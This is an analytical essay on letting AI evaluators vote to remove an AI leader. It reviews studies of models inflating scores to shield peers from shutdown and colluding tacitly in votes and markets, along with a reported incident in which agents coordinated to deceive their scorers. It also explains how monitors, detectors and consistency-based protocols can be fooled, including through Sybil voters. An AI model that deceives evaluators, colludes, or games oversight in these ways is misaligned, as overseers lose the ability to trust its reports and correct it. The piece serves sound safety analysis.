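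Gupta and colleagues also report that one judge never mentioned the consequences in 4,560 pieces of written reasoning. Their search terms included "production" and "consequence", which are common words, so finding none in that much text about harmful requests may mean the search was faulty. The softening, which does not depend on that result, could explain some score inflation, but not the extra help that good peers received, since every peer faced the same threat.

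The replication tested whether models aim to protect AI peers in particular by replacing the peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score, while keeping the relationship history the same. Across four models, evaluators protected the human about as much as the AI system, with no significant difference. Samples of this size can miss a moderate difference, but a special loyalty to AI systems, or to the evaluator's own model family, should have produced a large one.

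Reluctance to cause harm fits that result well. It also explains why models protected bad peers, even though they owed them nothing, and why Claude Haiku 4.5 objected on ethical grounds. It does not explain why a good history increased the protection, because shutdown harms a bad peer as much as a good one.

Weak evidence also suggests that safety training is not the source. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The combined rate of the four behaviours it measured barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1, although the model made fewer attempts to save a peer's files and the gap between its monitored and unmonitored behaviour grew. If later training had taught the model to spare peers, the combined rate should have risen. But the earliest stage the team could measure may already have included safety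 examples.

Imitation of human loyalty explains why evaluators give extra protection to friendly peers, which reluctance to harm does not. People give generous references to colleagues who have treated them well, and training data contains many examples of this. A model that copied the habit would favour peers that had treated it well over those that had treated it badly, whether they were human or AI. The two explanations together fit the published results better than either alone, because reluctance to harm accounts for the protection that every peer gets. Neither explanation requires the model to have a lasting goal of keeping AI systems alive.

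Role-play is harder to rule out. A memory file full of trust scores would stand out in a routine evaluation, and a model might infer that the file is meant to matter to the story. Earlier work by Google DeepMind gives some reason to suspect this. Kahn reports that the company traced much of the blackmail and scheming in self-preservation tests to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and that the behaviour almost disappeared without those prompts. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

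That is true of the goal, but the default prompt did push the models to act. It instructed them to make a plan and keep using tools until they finished, and it stated that they did not need permission to complete the task. The researchers later called this text "agency-eliciting".

The researchers also tested scenarios about deleting or moving a peer's files in agent software that companies use. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently protected its peer, although a shorter prompt again told it to carry on without permission. In 16 of these runs, agents noticed that the peer's model file was almost entirely empty, and two of them found the script that disguised it. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour. This is mild evidence against role-play, since an agent that was only playing a role might be expected to stop once it saw signs that the scenario was staged.

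Even if role-play is the whole explanation, the company still has the same problem. Its evaluators will also read files that describe a working relationship with the leader, and if an evaluator inflates a score to stay in character, that score counts as much as any other.

### Sparing a peer by vote

The agents in Rehm's fishing game also tended to spare peers, rejecting most laws that immediately removed a named agent. To isolate the effect of removal, Rehm compared one such law with a version that raised the chosen agent's catch limit instead. Support for the removal was 51.9 points lower than for the harmless version when the ballot displayed the immediate effect, but 8.3 points lower when the law deferred the effect to a future crisis.

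A reluctance to directly cause an identifiable agent's removal could explain both sets of results. Potter and colleagues' evaluators knew the peer by name and knew that their score would decide what happened to it. Claude Haiku 4.5's demand for an appeal also matches the behavior of Rehm's voters, who were much less willing to remove a peer when told that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning.

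Rehm doubts that the common factor is a general aversion to harm. Support fell by more than 10 points in only three of the eight models when Rehm added a note that the removed agent would not survive, and a note that the agent would leave unharmed changed little. Claude Haiku 4.5, which took part in both studies, does not appear to consistently oppose removing AI systems. When Rehm deferred the removal, every Haiku voter that mentioned the removal in its reasons still voted for the law.

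Voting against a removal law also differs from inflating a peer's scores. The voter disobeys no instruction and says nothing false, and may simply think the law is bad or fear being removed next, whereas an evaluator that marks wrong answers as right gives false evidence. A direct test would have the same models do both tasks with the same peer, then check whether those that inflate scores most also vote against removal most often. Without such a test, Rehm's low pass rates are not evidence that evaluators lie, and inflated scores do not show how those evaluators would vote if given an accurate file.

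### A removal rule that needs honest scores

Fortune (2026) reported the researchers' warning that agents could become reluctant to recommend shutdowns or flag failures. Even occasional leniency would weaken the company's rule. Suppose each of the seven evaluators still recognises a bad leader 70 percent of the time, but one in five of those that recognise it (an assumed rate, not a measured one) pass it anyway. Each evaluator then votes for removal with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If their votes are independent, the chance of removing the bad leader falls from 0.874 to 0.629 under simple majority, and from 0.647 to 0.336 if removal takes five votes. The supermajority makes the problem worse because three evaluators can block removal, instead of the four needed under simple majority.

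Mercy would have a compensating benefit if evaluators showed it equally to good leaders they had misjudged, because the risk of wrongly removing one by simple majority would fall from 0.126 to 0.062. Uniform mercy in effect raises the threshold for removal, which the company could offset with a stricter pass mark.

Adjusting the pass mark cannot correct for leniency that depends on the evaluators' relationship with the leader. A leader that has helped its evaluators would survive failures that would get a less helpful leader replaced, so no single pass mark is right for both. The company's leader assigns work and sets spending limits, which gives it many opportunities to help the systems that judge it, and it could gain their leniency without asking for anything in return.

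The baseline in the scoring experiment suggests not telling evaluators what a score will trigger. Software can store the pass mark and convert scores into votes. The company can also start new evaluators each Friday, with no memory of working with the leader. Evaluators can still learn what these measures are meant to keep from them. OpenBrain's evaluators learned about the threshold from a policy document they read during the task, and a file on the leader's week will probably show how it treated other agents.

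The company could check for leaks by giving its evaluators invented files about leaders that clearly fail, attaching the removal rule to half of them, and comparing the pass rates. It would need far more than 50 files of each kind to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

Refusals need a separate rule. If removal takes five of seven votes and a refusal does not count toward the five, three evaluators that refuse on principle can keep any leader in place. Refusals are at least visible, so the company can replace those evaluators for that vote and have a person read their objections.

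An inflated score is hardest to catch where no program can check the work. Nobody can prove that a creativity score of 82 should have been 74, and an evaluator could save a leader from replacement by judging one damaging decision generously, without writing anything false in its report.

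## Collusion among evaluators

An evaluator that inflates a score on its own changes one vote in seven. Evaluators collude when they coordinate their votes, openly or tacitly, for a purpose other than their assigned one, and this can change several votes at once. Collusion is hard to prove because evaluators that have never been in contact can return identical ballots. In experiments, language models have kept prices high together and jointly dropped a rule that they check each other's work, without being told to do either. No known published experiment has looked for unprompted collusion among AI systems that vote on a leader.

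### Four explanations for the same ballots

Suppose three of the company's seven evaluators give the leader a 6 every Friday for a month, while the other four give it a 3. The three may have explicitly agreed to do this. For example, one may have messaged the other two to propose that they all pass the leader, because it controls their computing budget.

Evaluators can collude through tacit reciprocity, without any message proposing it. One evaluator votes to keep a system that another depends on, the other does the same in return, and each continues as long as the other does.

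The three might instead support the leader because it belongs to their model family, even if they got nothing in return. In the leader elections described earlier, agents formed factions around family labels, even when the labels were false.

Finally, the three may simply have misread the file in the same way. This is shared error, and it involves no coordination at all.

Language models can give matching answers without being told to. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments on people, each with several equally good answers. When told only to pick an answer, the seven models in the main analysis agreed with one another more than the people had. Models from the same family agreed even more. One model often wrote an elaborate justification when it had in effect just chosen the first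 option in a shuffled list. The questions had no right answers, so the matches were not errors, but a habit like choosing the first option could produce a block of identical votes.

A company can test the explanations by replaying a vote with one condition changed, which is impossible with a human committee.

| Explanation | What the votes depend on | Change that should break the pattern |
|---|---|---|
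| Explicit agreement | A promise in a message or in memory | Close the channel and erase the memory |
| Tacit reciprocity | How the peer voted before | Hide past votes, or remove the benefit of being spared |
| Shared identity | The leader's family label | Remove or switch the label |
| Shared error | The contents of the file | Correct or reword the misleading part |

If new copies of the three evaluators, with no memories, messages or labels, still give the leader a 6, shared error is the most likely explanation. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses a related comparison, measuring how far a judge's ratings move from its blind ratings when the judge sees information about its peers. The company would need to replay many files because one Friday's vote provides only seven ballots.

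Reading evaluators' messages is not enough to detect collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to push through the option that the evidence did not support. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. The ballots revealed successful collusion almost perfectly, but only after the vote, and only because the researchers knew which option the colluders favoured. A company still assessing whether its leader is any good does not have that information.

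Mohsin and Rahman also tested a published detector that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. The detector could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that had received the same instruction and refused. A company relying on it might therefore remove an evaluator that had been offered a bribe and turned it down.

### What three colluding votes can do

Assume again that an honest evaluator is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If three of the seven collude to protect a bad leader, only four honest votes remain. Removal by simple majority takes four votes, so all four honest evaluators must recognise the leader as bad:

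0.7⁴ = 0.240

Without collusion, the probability was 0.874. If removal takes five votes, the four honest evaluators can never remove the leader, even if they are all certain it is bad.

The three can also attack a good leader. They supply three votes for removal, so under simple majority they need only one honest evaluator to make a mistake:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.760

Under the five-vote rule they need at least two mistakes. The probability is 1 minus the chance of no mistakes and the chance of exactly one:

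1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 1 − 0.240 − 0.412 = 0.348

The same method gives the results for smaller groups of colluders.

| Colluders among the seven | Bad leader goes despite protection (4 votes needed) | Bad leader goes despite protection (5 needed) | Good leader goes under attack (4 needed) | Good leader goes under attack (5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.874 | 0.647 | 0.126 | 0.029 |
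| 1 | 0.744 | 0.420 | 0.256 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.168 | 0.472 | 0.163 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.760 | 0.348 |

Requiring more votes to remove a leader limits purges but also makes incumbents harder to replace. With three colluders, raising the threshold from four votes to five cuts a good leader's weekly risk of removal by more than half, but makes it impossible to remove a leader the colluders protect.

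Weekly voting worsens the trade-off of a higher threshold. A good leader under attack lasts an average of 1.3 votes under simple majority and 2.9 under the five-vote rule, so the higher threshold delays its removal by only a week or two. The colluders can therefore keep attacking until a successor suits them, then protect it. If that successor was bad, the honest evaluators would remove it after about four votes on average under simple majority, but could never remove it under the five-vote rule.

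### When mutual protection lasts

Suppose the evaluators also vote every week on whether to keep one another, and two of them, A and B, spare each other. An evaluator loses c by sparing a peer, for example in points deducted for an inaccurate score. It gains b by being spared, perhaps another week of operation. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight an evaluator puts on the next round relative to this one.

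If both keep their side of the arrangement, each gains b − c every week. Counting later weeks at their reduced weight, the total is

(b − c) × (1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c) ÷ (1 − w)

If A betrays B, A still receives b this week and saves the cost c. But B then stops sparing A, so A gains nothing afterwards. Staying loyal is at least as good as betrayal when

(b − c) ÷ (1 − w) ≥ b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c ≥ b − wb, which simplifies to

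w ≥ c ÷ b

Suppose an evaluator loses 1 point by sparing a peer and gains 4 by being spared. Mutual protection is then stable as long as each evaluator values next week's points at least a quarter as much as this week's. It may still never arise, because two evaluators that don't already spare each other have no reason to start.

The condition depends on A and B meeting again and noticing a betrayal. Research on human cartels points to the same requirements. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that include a small group that interacts repeatedly, members that can observe and punish cheating, high barriers to newcomers, and weak outside monitoring. A permanent panel of seven evaluators that see one another's votes would meet most of these conditions.

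Random panels make another meeting less likely. Let q be the chance that A and B serve together in any later week. Betrayal still saves c now, but it costs A only the future weeks in which they would have met, so loyalty pays when

c ≤ w × q × (b − c) ÷ (1 − w)

When q = 1, this is the same as the earlier condition. With the same costs and a weight of 0.9, betrayal becomes the better choice only if q falls below 0.037, or about one week in 27. If the company draws seven evaluators at random each week, it needs a pool of at least 35 to get q that low. Even a pool that large won't prevent collusion if it consists of copies that recognize and spare one another, because every panel will then contain many partners.

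A secret ballot lowers the chance that B finds out about a betrayal. That chance enters the formula in the same place as q, so with these numbers secrecy has to hold in more than 26 weeks out of 27. Publishing the count can break secrecy, since a seven-to-nil result reveals every vote. The company could announce only whether the leader stays and keep the individual ballots for auditors. Idowu and colleagues describe the equivalent in human auctions, where sealed bids let a cartel member undercut the others without immediate detection. Secrecy helps less when A's vote is the one that removes B, because A then loses its protector anyway.

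Fixed terms discourage collusion by giving the evaluators' relationship a known end. In the last vote, neither evaluator has a reason to spare the other, because there is no future favour to earn. Both can foresee this, so they also have no reason to spare each other in the vote before, and so on back to the first. A term of a single vote is simpler and doesn't rely on evaluators reasoning backwards, because there is no later vote in which to return a favour. But a replacement that inherits its predecessor's memory is not really a new evaluator, so the relationship may continue after the term ends.

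All three measures are meant to stop evaluators from trading favors out of self-interest. An evaluator that tends to avoid shutting down peers, as in the peer-preservation experiments, may lose nothing by sparing one. Then c is zero and the condition always holds, however often the company changes the panel.

### Reviewers that waived a rule together

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested a situation close to the company's. Two agents each checked a short program for bugs, exchanged messages, and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log, but logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and a message could hold only 200, so the rules required agents to reject. Agents also earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, which usually favoured accepting.

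Cahyono called an episode collusive if both agents accepted. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. For the main tests, Cahyono saved the histories of 45 rewarded pairs that had colluded twice, 15 each from GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Nine of these pairs had begun with an explicit agreement, and the other 36 without one. In one of the nine, for instance, a Gemini agent suggested that they accept if their conclusions "seem reasonable".

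After a notice that rewards had ended, GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 56 percent of episodes, DeepSeek pairs in 100 percent and Gemini pairs in 97 percent. Accepting no longer earned the agents anything, which suggests that they were not simply trading favours. The behaviour also did not depend much on the partner. When Cahyono stopped the rewards and replaced one agent with a new copy that had no memory, the new copy never accepted, but the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents still accepted in 73 percent of their verdicts, DeepSeek agents in 99 percent and Gemini agents in 56 percent. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents about the replacement made no difference.

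In these results, each agent seems to have learned separately that a summary is good enough, rather than agreeing with the others to accept one. Cahyono reaches a similar conclusion, and accepts that it was reasonable at first to relax a rule that was impossible to follow. The pairs were not shielding bad work either. When complete logs could get through, agents with a history of colluding accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. "Collusion" here therefore means something milder than three evaluators protecting a leader they know is bad.

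The persistence of collusion is still a problem when AI systems vote. With rewards in place, Cahyono paired an experienced agent with a newcomer from a different model family, and the two were colluding within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 for two new agents from the same pairs of families. Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, so the results may exaggerate how persistent collusion is in general.

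### Tacit collusion in markets

Economists have studied tacit collusion mainly through prices. Competing sellers all earn more if they keep prices high, but each can gain at first by undercutting the rest. Similarly, an evaluator can gain by voting to replace a peer that votes to keep it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises work by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents priced above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. The researchers looked for an explanation in reward and punishment, where sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate against a cut.

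In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) placed four sellers in a simulated market for 200 rounds. The sellers could not communicate and were instructed to maximise long-run profit. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 2.05. If all four charged 2.05, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 would raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round and reduce each rival's to 0.08.

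Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies and ran every type of market 20 times. Sellers that all used Claude captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini sellers 72 percent and DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above the most profitable level and drove customers away, not because they were competing hard.

Retaliation explains little of this. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers lowered their price following only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude sellers following 18 percent. Shared habits seem to have mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, and an outside observer could easily mistake these markets for cartels. Each seller in them earned less than half the competitive profit, and the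 agents described this as stable cooperation.

Mixing model families did not reliably reduce collusion. On Lee's scale, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 the full gain from collusion, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, higher than markets with either model alone. The market with one seller from each family scored only 0.02, but the drop was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of mixed markets tested.

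Other experiments have had mixed results. Keppo, Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that pairs of patient agents kept prices above the competitive level, consistent with the reciprocity condition, and that mixing types of agent weakened the effect. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it, because the smaller model could follow the larger one's price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters colluded tacitly, and that random noise, if anything, made the collusion worse.

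These sellers had a direct reason to keep prices high. The company's evaluators need not have a comparable stake in the leader's survival, provided that the leader doesn't control their budgets or jobs. Rates of collusion in markets therefore can't be used to predict how often evaluators would collude, though they do show that models can coordinate without exchanging messages.

### Voters that one system controls

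An AI system that can create other AI systems can create its own partners in collusion. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that a network without a trusted authority to verify identities can almost never prevent one participant from posing as many.

A commenter raised the same objection in the forum discussion about letting AI systems "vote out" an uncooperative one. The commenter argued that a reasonably clever AI could build a swarm of small, stupid AIs that always sided with it, then vote out anyone it disliked and behave however it wanted. One supporter of such voting conceded that the objection was legitimate, and compared the tactic to a politician encouraging immigration to gain the newcomers' votes.

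A few false voters can protect a leader. Suppose all seven of the company's evaluators want the leader gone, and removal takes 70 percent of the whole electorate. Four false voters would save it, because seven votes out of 11 is only 64 percent. An attacker would need 17 false voters to remove a good leader that all seven support. Under a simple majority, saving the opposed leader would take seven false voters and removing the supported one would take eight. The company's leader may already commission agents as part of its job, so it could create four without attracting attention.

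Another participant in the discussion replied that AI systems should not automatically get one vote each. On this view, an AI system has only the authority that humans have entrusted to it, directly or indirectly, so making a thousand copies adds no votes. In the company, someone other than the leader must therefore admit each evaluator, and the number of seats must stay fixed however many agents are running.

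This answer works against simple copying, but it moves the decision about who may vote outside the selection loop. If AI systems admit the voters, a group that controls admissions can still fill the electorate with its allies. If people admit them, the most important decision still depends on human judgement, even if no person approves individual results.

Fixed seats also don't guarantee that the evaluators holding them are independent. A leader could gain another vote without adding an evaluator by influencing an existing one through its instructions or memory. Idowu and colleagues raise the related problem that developers can copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost, so a banned system can return under a new name. A register would need to record which model, instructions and memory each evaluator uses, and who can change them.

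### Coordination that nobody planned

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated on a large scale, even though their developer had tried to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were not voting on anything, and they did not elect or remove a leader.

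Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in deceiving the software that scored them. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined it because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent became a coordinator without being elected, and while active it sent an estimated 10 percent of all assignments between agents.

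Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Simple reciprocity does not explain this well, since an agent whose run was about to end could expect little in return. However, recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose. For these agents, both b and c in the earlier condition were small.

The incident involved explicit communication, so it provides little evidence about tacit collusion. It matters to the company mainly because it shows that separation between evaluators needs to be tested rather than assumed. A design that depends on evaluators never exchanging messages fails if one evaluator can write to any system that another can read.

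### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Erasing memory produced the clearest result, ending collusion in all 45 of Cahyono's saved pairs, but only when both agents lost all their memory. When Cahyono removed only the old messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts, collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and removed part. Starting seven new evaluators every Friday would erase all memory, including anything the previous evaluators had legitimately learned about the leader. It would not affect shared errors or favoritism toward models of the same family, which come from the models themselves.

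Using evaluators from different model families is a sensible precaution against loyalty to a shared identity, but Lee's market experiments and Cahyono's experiments with newcomers show that models from different companies can also collude. None of these experiments tested evaluators trained separately to keep their judgements independent. Existing models from rival companies are only a rough substitute, because their errors often coincide.

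Rules work better when something enforces them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of simulated firms that could collude by dividing a market between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs with no rules. A written prohibition did not reliably reduce it, but the rate fell to 5.6 percent when software checked the market results and applied published penalties. The researchers were testing their own system, with 90 runs per condition. The company would find enforcement harder, because software can measure how two firms have divided a market but cannot easily determine whether a lenient score was dishonest.

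In Cahyono's experiment, penalties without an explanation did little to reduce collusion. When models lost 10 points for each improper acceptance, the collusion rate was still 66 percent for GPT-6-Luna, 100 percent for DeepSeek and 98 percent for Gemini. Adding a message that named the violation lowered the rates to 19, 82 and 86 percent, respectively.

Rewards for reporting collusion have worked well against human cartels. Idowu and colleagues cite the truck manufacturer MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price-fixing cartel. They propose a similar rule for AI agents, in which the first to report collusion escapes punishment, along with dedicated whistleblower agents. The proposal has no known test on AI systems. Among AI systems that vote on each other, a generous reward could encourage false accusations, and rewards would not reveal errors that evaluators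 share without colluding.

Asking the agents directly may be worth trying first. In an additional test, Cahyono had an auditor ask GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log, and warned them that the partner would lose 10 points if they said no. Agents with a history of colluding had accepted their partner's work in 50 of 60 verdicts, but all 60 of their answers to the auditor were truthful, even though they received no reward for this. The result comes from ten pairs using one model, and the evaluators in the peer-preservation experiments were far less candid when telling the truth would have led to a peer being shut down.

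## Could the arrangement sustain itself?

The company's evaluators might show no sign of collusion this Friday but still go wrong after a year of votes and several replacements. Supporters of selection without human review believe the arrangement could correct itself indefinitely, because AI systems would have reasons to expose one another's faults. How plausible this is depends on what the arrangement is supposed to sustain.

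The arrangement could sustain itself in three senses. It could keep running, with evaluators voting every week and a successor taking over whenever they remove a leader. Even this can fail, as when the survivors in Emergence World approved a new member that never appeared. The evaluators could also stay competent, recognising bad leaders as reliably as they did at the start and replacing them with good ones. Third, the arrangement could keep its original purpose. The company wants leaders that fill orders and report honestly, but evaluators might gradually come to prefer leaders that give them large computing budgets, and could be very good at choosing them.

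### The case for a loop that corrects itself

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, the science-fiction writer David Brin argues that people will soon be too slow to track what AI systems do, and that only other AI systems will be quick enough to catch them cheating. He would therefore have them compete and inform on one another. A rival doesn't need good motives to be useful. If the company's deputy can win the top post by proving that the leader hid a failure, it has a strong reason to look for one. Brin (2023) points to markets, democracy, science, courts and sport, where he thinks competition under fair rules has worked imperfectly but far better than any other method. Brin (2026) would also make the most advanced AI systems earn the right to call themselves "I" by first criticising one another's worthiness.

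Brin says competition requires the systems to have separate identities, because without them there are no rivals. He also agrees with a correspondent that competitive games need rules and referees. Rivalry could therefore help a loop stay good at finding faults, but the loop's purpose would still depend on whoever writes the rules.

A contributor to an online AI safety forum argues that cooperative systems would keep their positions. Once they hold most of the power, a newcomer does better by joining them than by fighting them, because the established systems can withhold information or cut the electricity to a hostile data centre. They also keep evaluating one another after deployment, so a system with bad motives would have to behave well all the time to hide them, which takes effort. The contributor compares the arrangement to an immune system, which can tolerate a few defectors if it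 works well enough.

This is a good argument that the loop would keep running, but it gives much less reason to think the loop would serve a good purpose. A coalition of evaluators that protects failing leaders could use the same methods to punish a whistleblower. The contributor accepts that other goals can also reinforce themselves, and that the process needs some aligned systems to start with.

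The proposal for separately developed guardian AIs, mentioned at the beginning, is more relevant to the question of purpose. It is modeled on the separation of powers in human government, so important actions would need agreement among the guardians. A catastrophe would require more than half of them to turn harmful, hide it from the rest, and stay coordinated for a long time without setting off an alarm. Under the proposal, no guardian has to be perfectly aligned as long as their failures are not perfectly correlated.

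That condition is too weak. If five guardians each have a 10 percent chance of turning harmful, and any three harmful ones can overpower the rest, the chance of disaster is about 0.9 percent when their failures are independent. If a common cause makes all five succeed or fail together half the time, the chance rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9, or about 5.4 percent. The failures are still far from perfectly correlated, but using five guardians instead of one now cuts the risk by less than half.

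The author acknowledges other weaknesses. Guardians might all start seeking influence over their supervisors, or coordinate through their surroundings without exchanging messages. One might also shut another down as a pre-emptive defence. The author expects people to settle disputes between guardians, so the proposal still relies on human judgement.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, rejects this approach. It compares the rival AIs to a city of feuding sociopaths nominally governed by a few children, who reward anyone who informs on a plot. The children lose control once the sociopaths can take the reward themselves. The comparison assumes that the systems are far more capable than their overseers and have no loyalty to them, so it doesn't describe today's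 evaluators well. But it does illustrate a real requirement, that the competitors must not be able to seize the reward. In the company, the reward is a post that comes with control over money and other agents.

### The Multi-Box Protocol

Another argument is that AI systems can agree on the truth more easily than on a lie. Negozio illustrates this with students who blame a flat tyre for missing an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre was flat. Honest students give the same answer without planning, while liars who forgot to agree on a tyre probably won't. The Multi-Box Protocol tries to build a complete selection system on this idea.

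Each superintelligence starts in its own "box", where it cannot contact people or the other systems. It can read and add to a shared record of submissions, but it cannot see how the others evaluate them. It also cannot freely use a large memory, because it might then simulate the others and copy their verdicts.

The system then tries to make itself aligned by changing its own hardware or software. The other systems vote on each change, but they consider only whether it would make escape more likely and whether new hardware fits the budget. The system does not have to show that the change improves its alignment.

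When a system believes that it is aligned, it submits a proof written in ordinary language. The other systems either validate the proof or try to demonstrate a flaw in it. No person marks their answers, so the software decides which systems are right by comparing every pair over their recent evaluations and finding the largest set in which each pair agrees at or above a chosen rate. Negozio calls this set the consistent group, and the protocol treats the group's majority verdict as the truth.

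Systems whose verdicts match the majority gain reputation, and the others lose it. A system can also report a hidden message in another's submissions. If the consistent group confirms the report, the reporting system gains an extremely large amount of reputation and the protocol terminates the accused system. If the report is false, the reporting system loses reputation.

To leave its box, a system needs a high reputation and a proof validated by several other high-reputation systems. After the first release, an already released system must also check the record before another system can leave. The remaining systems stay in operation because, Negozio reasons, systems that expected termination after the first release would have good reason to cheat or escape from the start.

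### The premise behind the proof

Negozio proves that the consistent group will almost certainly consist of exactly the honest systems, given enough evaluations. The proof allows honest systems to make mistakes, as long as each is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. It also assumes that two systems agree on any item with a probability of exactly one half if either is not honest.

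Under these assumptions the method works well. Two honest systems that are each wrong 10 percent of the time agree with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time, so an agreement threshold of 0.66 separates these pairs from pairs of honest systems. With seven systems and 200 evaluated items, the chance of identifying the wrong group is at most about 0.5 percent by Negozio's formula.

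However, the assumption about dishonest systems is very demanding. Let a be the probability that a dishonest system gives the right verdict, and let it evaluate the same item as an honest system that is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

This equals one half only if a is also one half. The proof therefore applies only to dishonest systems that are no more accurate than a coin toss, and a competent deceiver would be more accurate. A system that answers 99 out of 100 items truthfully, and lies only about the one proof it is trying to get accepted, agrees with each honest system 89 percent of the time, which is more often than the honest systems agree with each other. It would join the consistent group and build an excellent reputation before its one lie.

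The assumption also fails if dishonest systems happen to follow the same simple rule. Say that four of the seven validate every proof, and that half of the proofs are sound. These four agree with each honest system half the time, just as Negozio assumes, but they agree with one another every time. They form the largest consistent group without needing to communicate, so the software accepts every proof and penalises the three honest systems whenever they point out a real flaw. The protocol also gives the four an incentive to approve proofs, because validators earn extra reputation when a proof leads to a release.

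Lying is easier in the protocol than the story about the tyre suggests. Two liars who each pick one of a car's four tyres at random match only a quarter of the time. But a proof is either valid or invalid, so two systems that are both wrong about it always give the same answer.

Negozio gives two replies to the worry that systems might converge on something false. First, he argues that there are infinitely many false definitions of alignment but only one true one, so systems that cannot communicate would not settle on the same false definition. But systems with different false definitions can reach the same verdict, and the software counts only verdicts. Second, he conjectures that intelligent agents' opinions converge on the truth as their intelligence grows without limit. Present models are far from that limit, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the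 models improved.

Even if the premise held, the protocol would not run indefinitely, because every release or termination shrinks the group and nothing replaces the systems that leave. Negozio acknowledges that too few might eventually remain for the statistics to work, and proposes that a released system should then do the verifying, which would make the check depend on one evaluator.

### Selection by approval

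In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that describes how selection changes the average of any trait. It applies to AI systems as well as to animals, provided that some systems leave more copies than others. Let z be a system's quality, w the number of copies it leaves in the next round, and Δz the difference in quality between the system and its copies. Then

change in average quality = covariance(w, z) ÷ average(w) + average(w × Δz) ÷ average(w)

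The covariance is positive if better systems tend to leave more copies and negative if worse ones do. The rest of the equation accounts for differences between copies and their originals.

For example, the company might have four systems and use its evaluators' votes to decide how many copies of each to run next month.

| Quality of the system | Copies when votes track quality | Copies when votes run against quality |
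|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average quality afterwards | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The four systems start with an average quality of 5 and leave an average of one copy each. If votes track quality, the covariance between quality and number of copies is (2 × 8 + 1 × 6 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 2) ÷ 4 − 5, or 1.5, so the average quality rises to 6.5. If votes run against quality, the covariance is −1.5 and the average falls to 3.5. The voting procedure is the same in both cases, and the evaluators might be equally satisfied with the results.

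Selection by vote improves quality only to the extent that the evaluators approve of good work. A system of quality 2 can win if it flatters its evaluators or assigns them easy tasks. Imperfect copying can also cancel the gains. If every copy is 1.5 points worse than its original, perhaps because it inherits a memory full of outdated instructions, average quality stays at 5 even if the evaluators vote sensibly.

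Even when selection works well, the average can't rise above 8 without new candidates, because voting can't produce a system better than the best one already present. Once the average reaches 8, every system is a copy of the same original. If the company also draws its evaluators from these winners, their votes become less independent with each round, and a process that selects well can gradually lose its ability to recognise quality.

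### An electorate that appoints its own members

A similar problem arises when evaluators choose who joins them. Suppose nine evaluators are split into factions of five and four, and a simple majority can replace one member each round with a candidate of its choice. If the larger faction replaces an opponent with an ally each time, it will hold every seat after four rounds, whether its judgement is better or worse than that of the members it removed.

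A majority of the evaluators can take over the whole group without conspiring. Each majority only has to prefer new members whose past verdicts resemble its own, which might look like a reasonable test of competence. After the takeover, the evaluators will probably vote unanimously, which could easily be mistaken for strong agreement about the leader.

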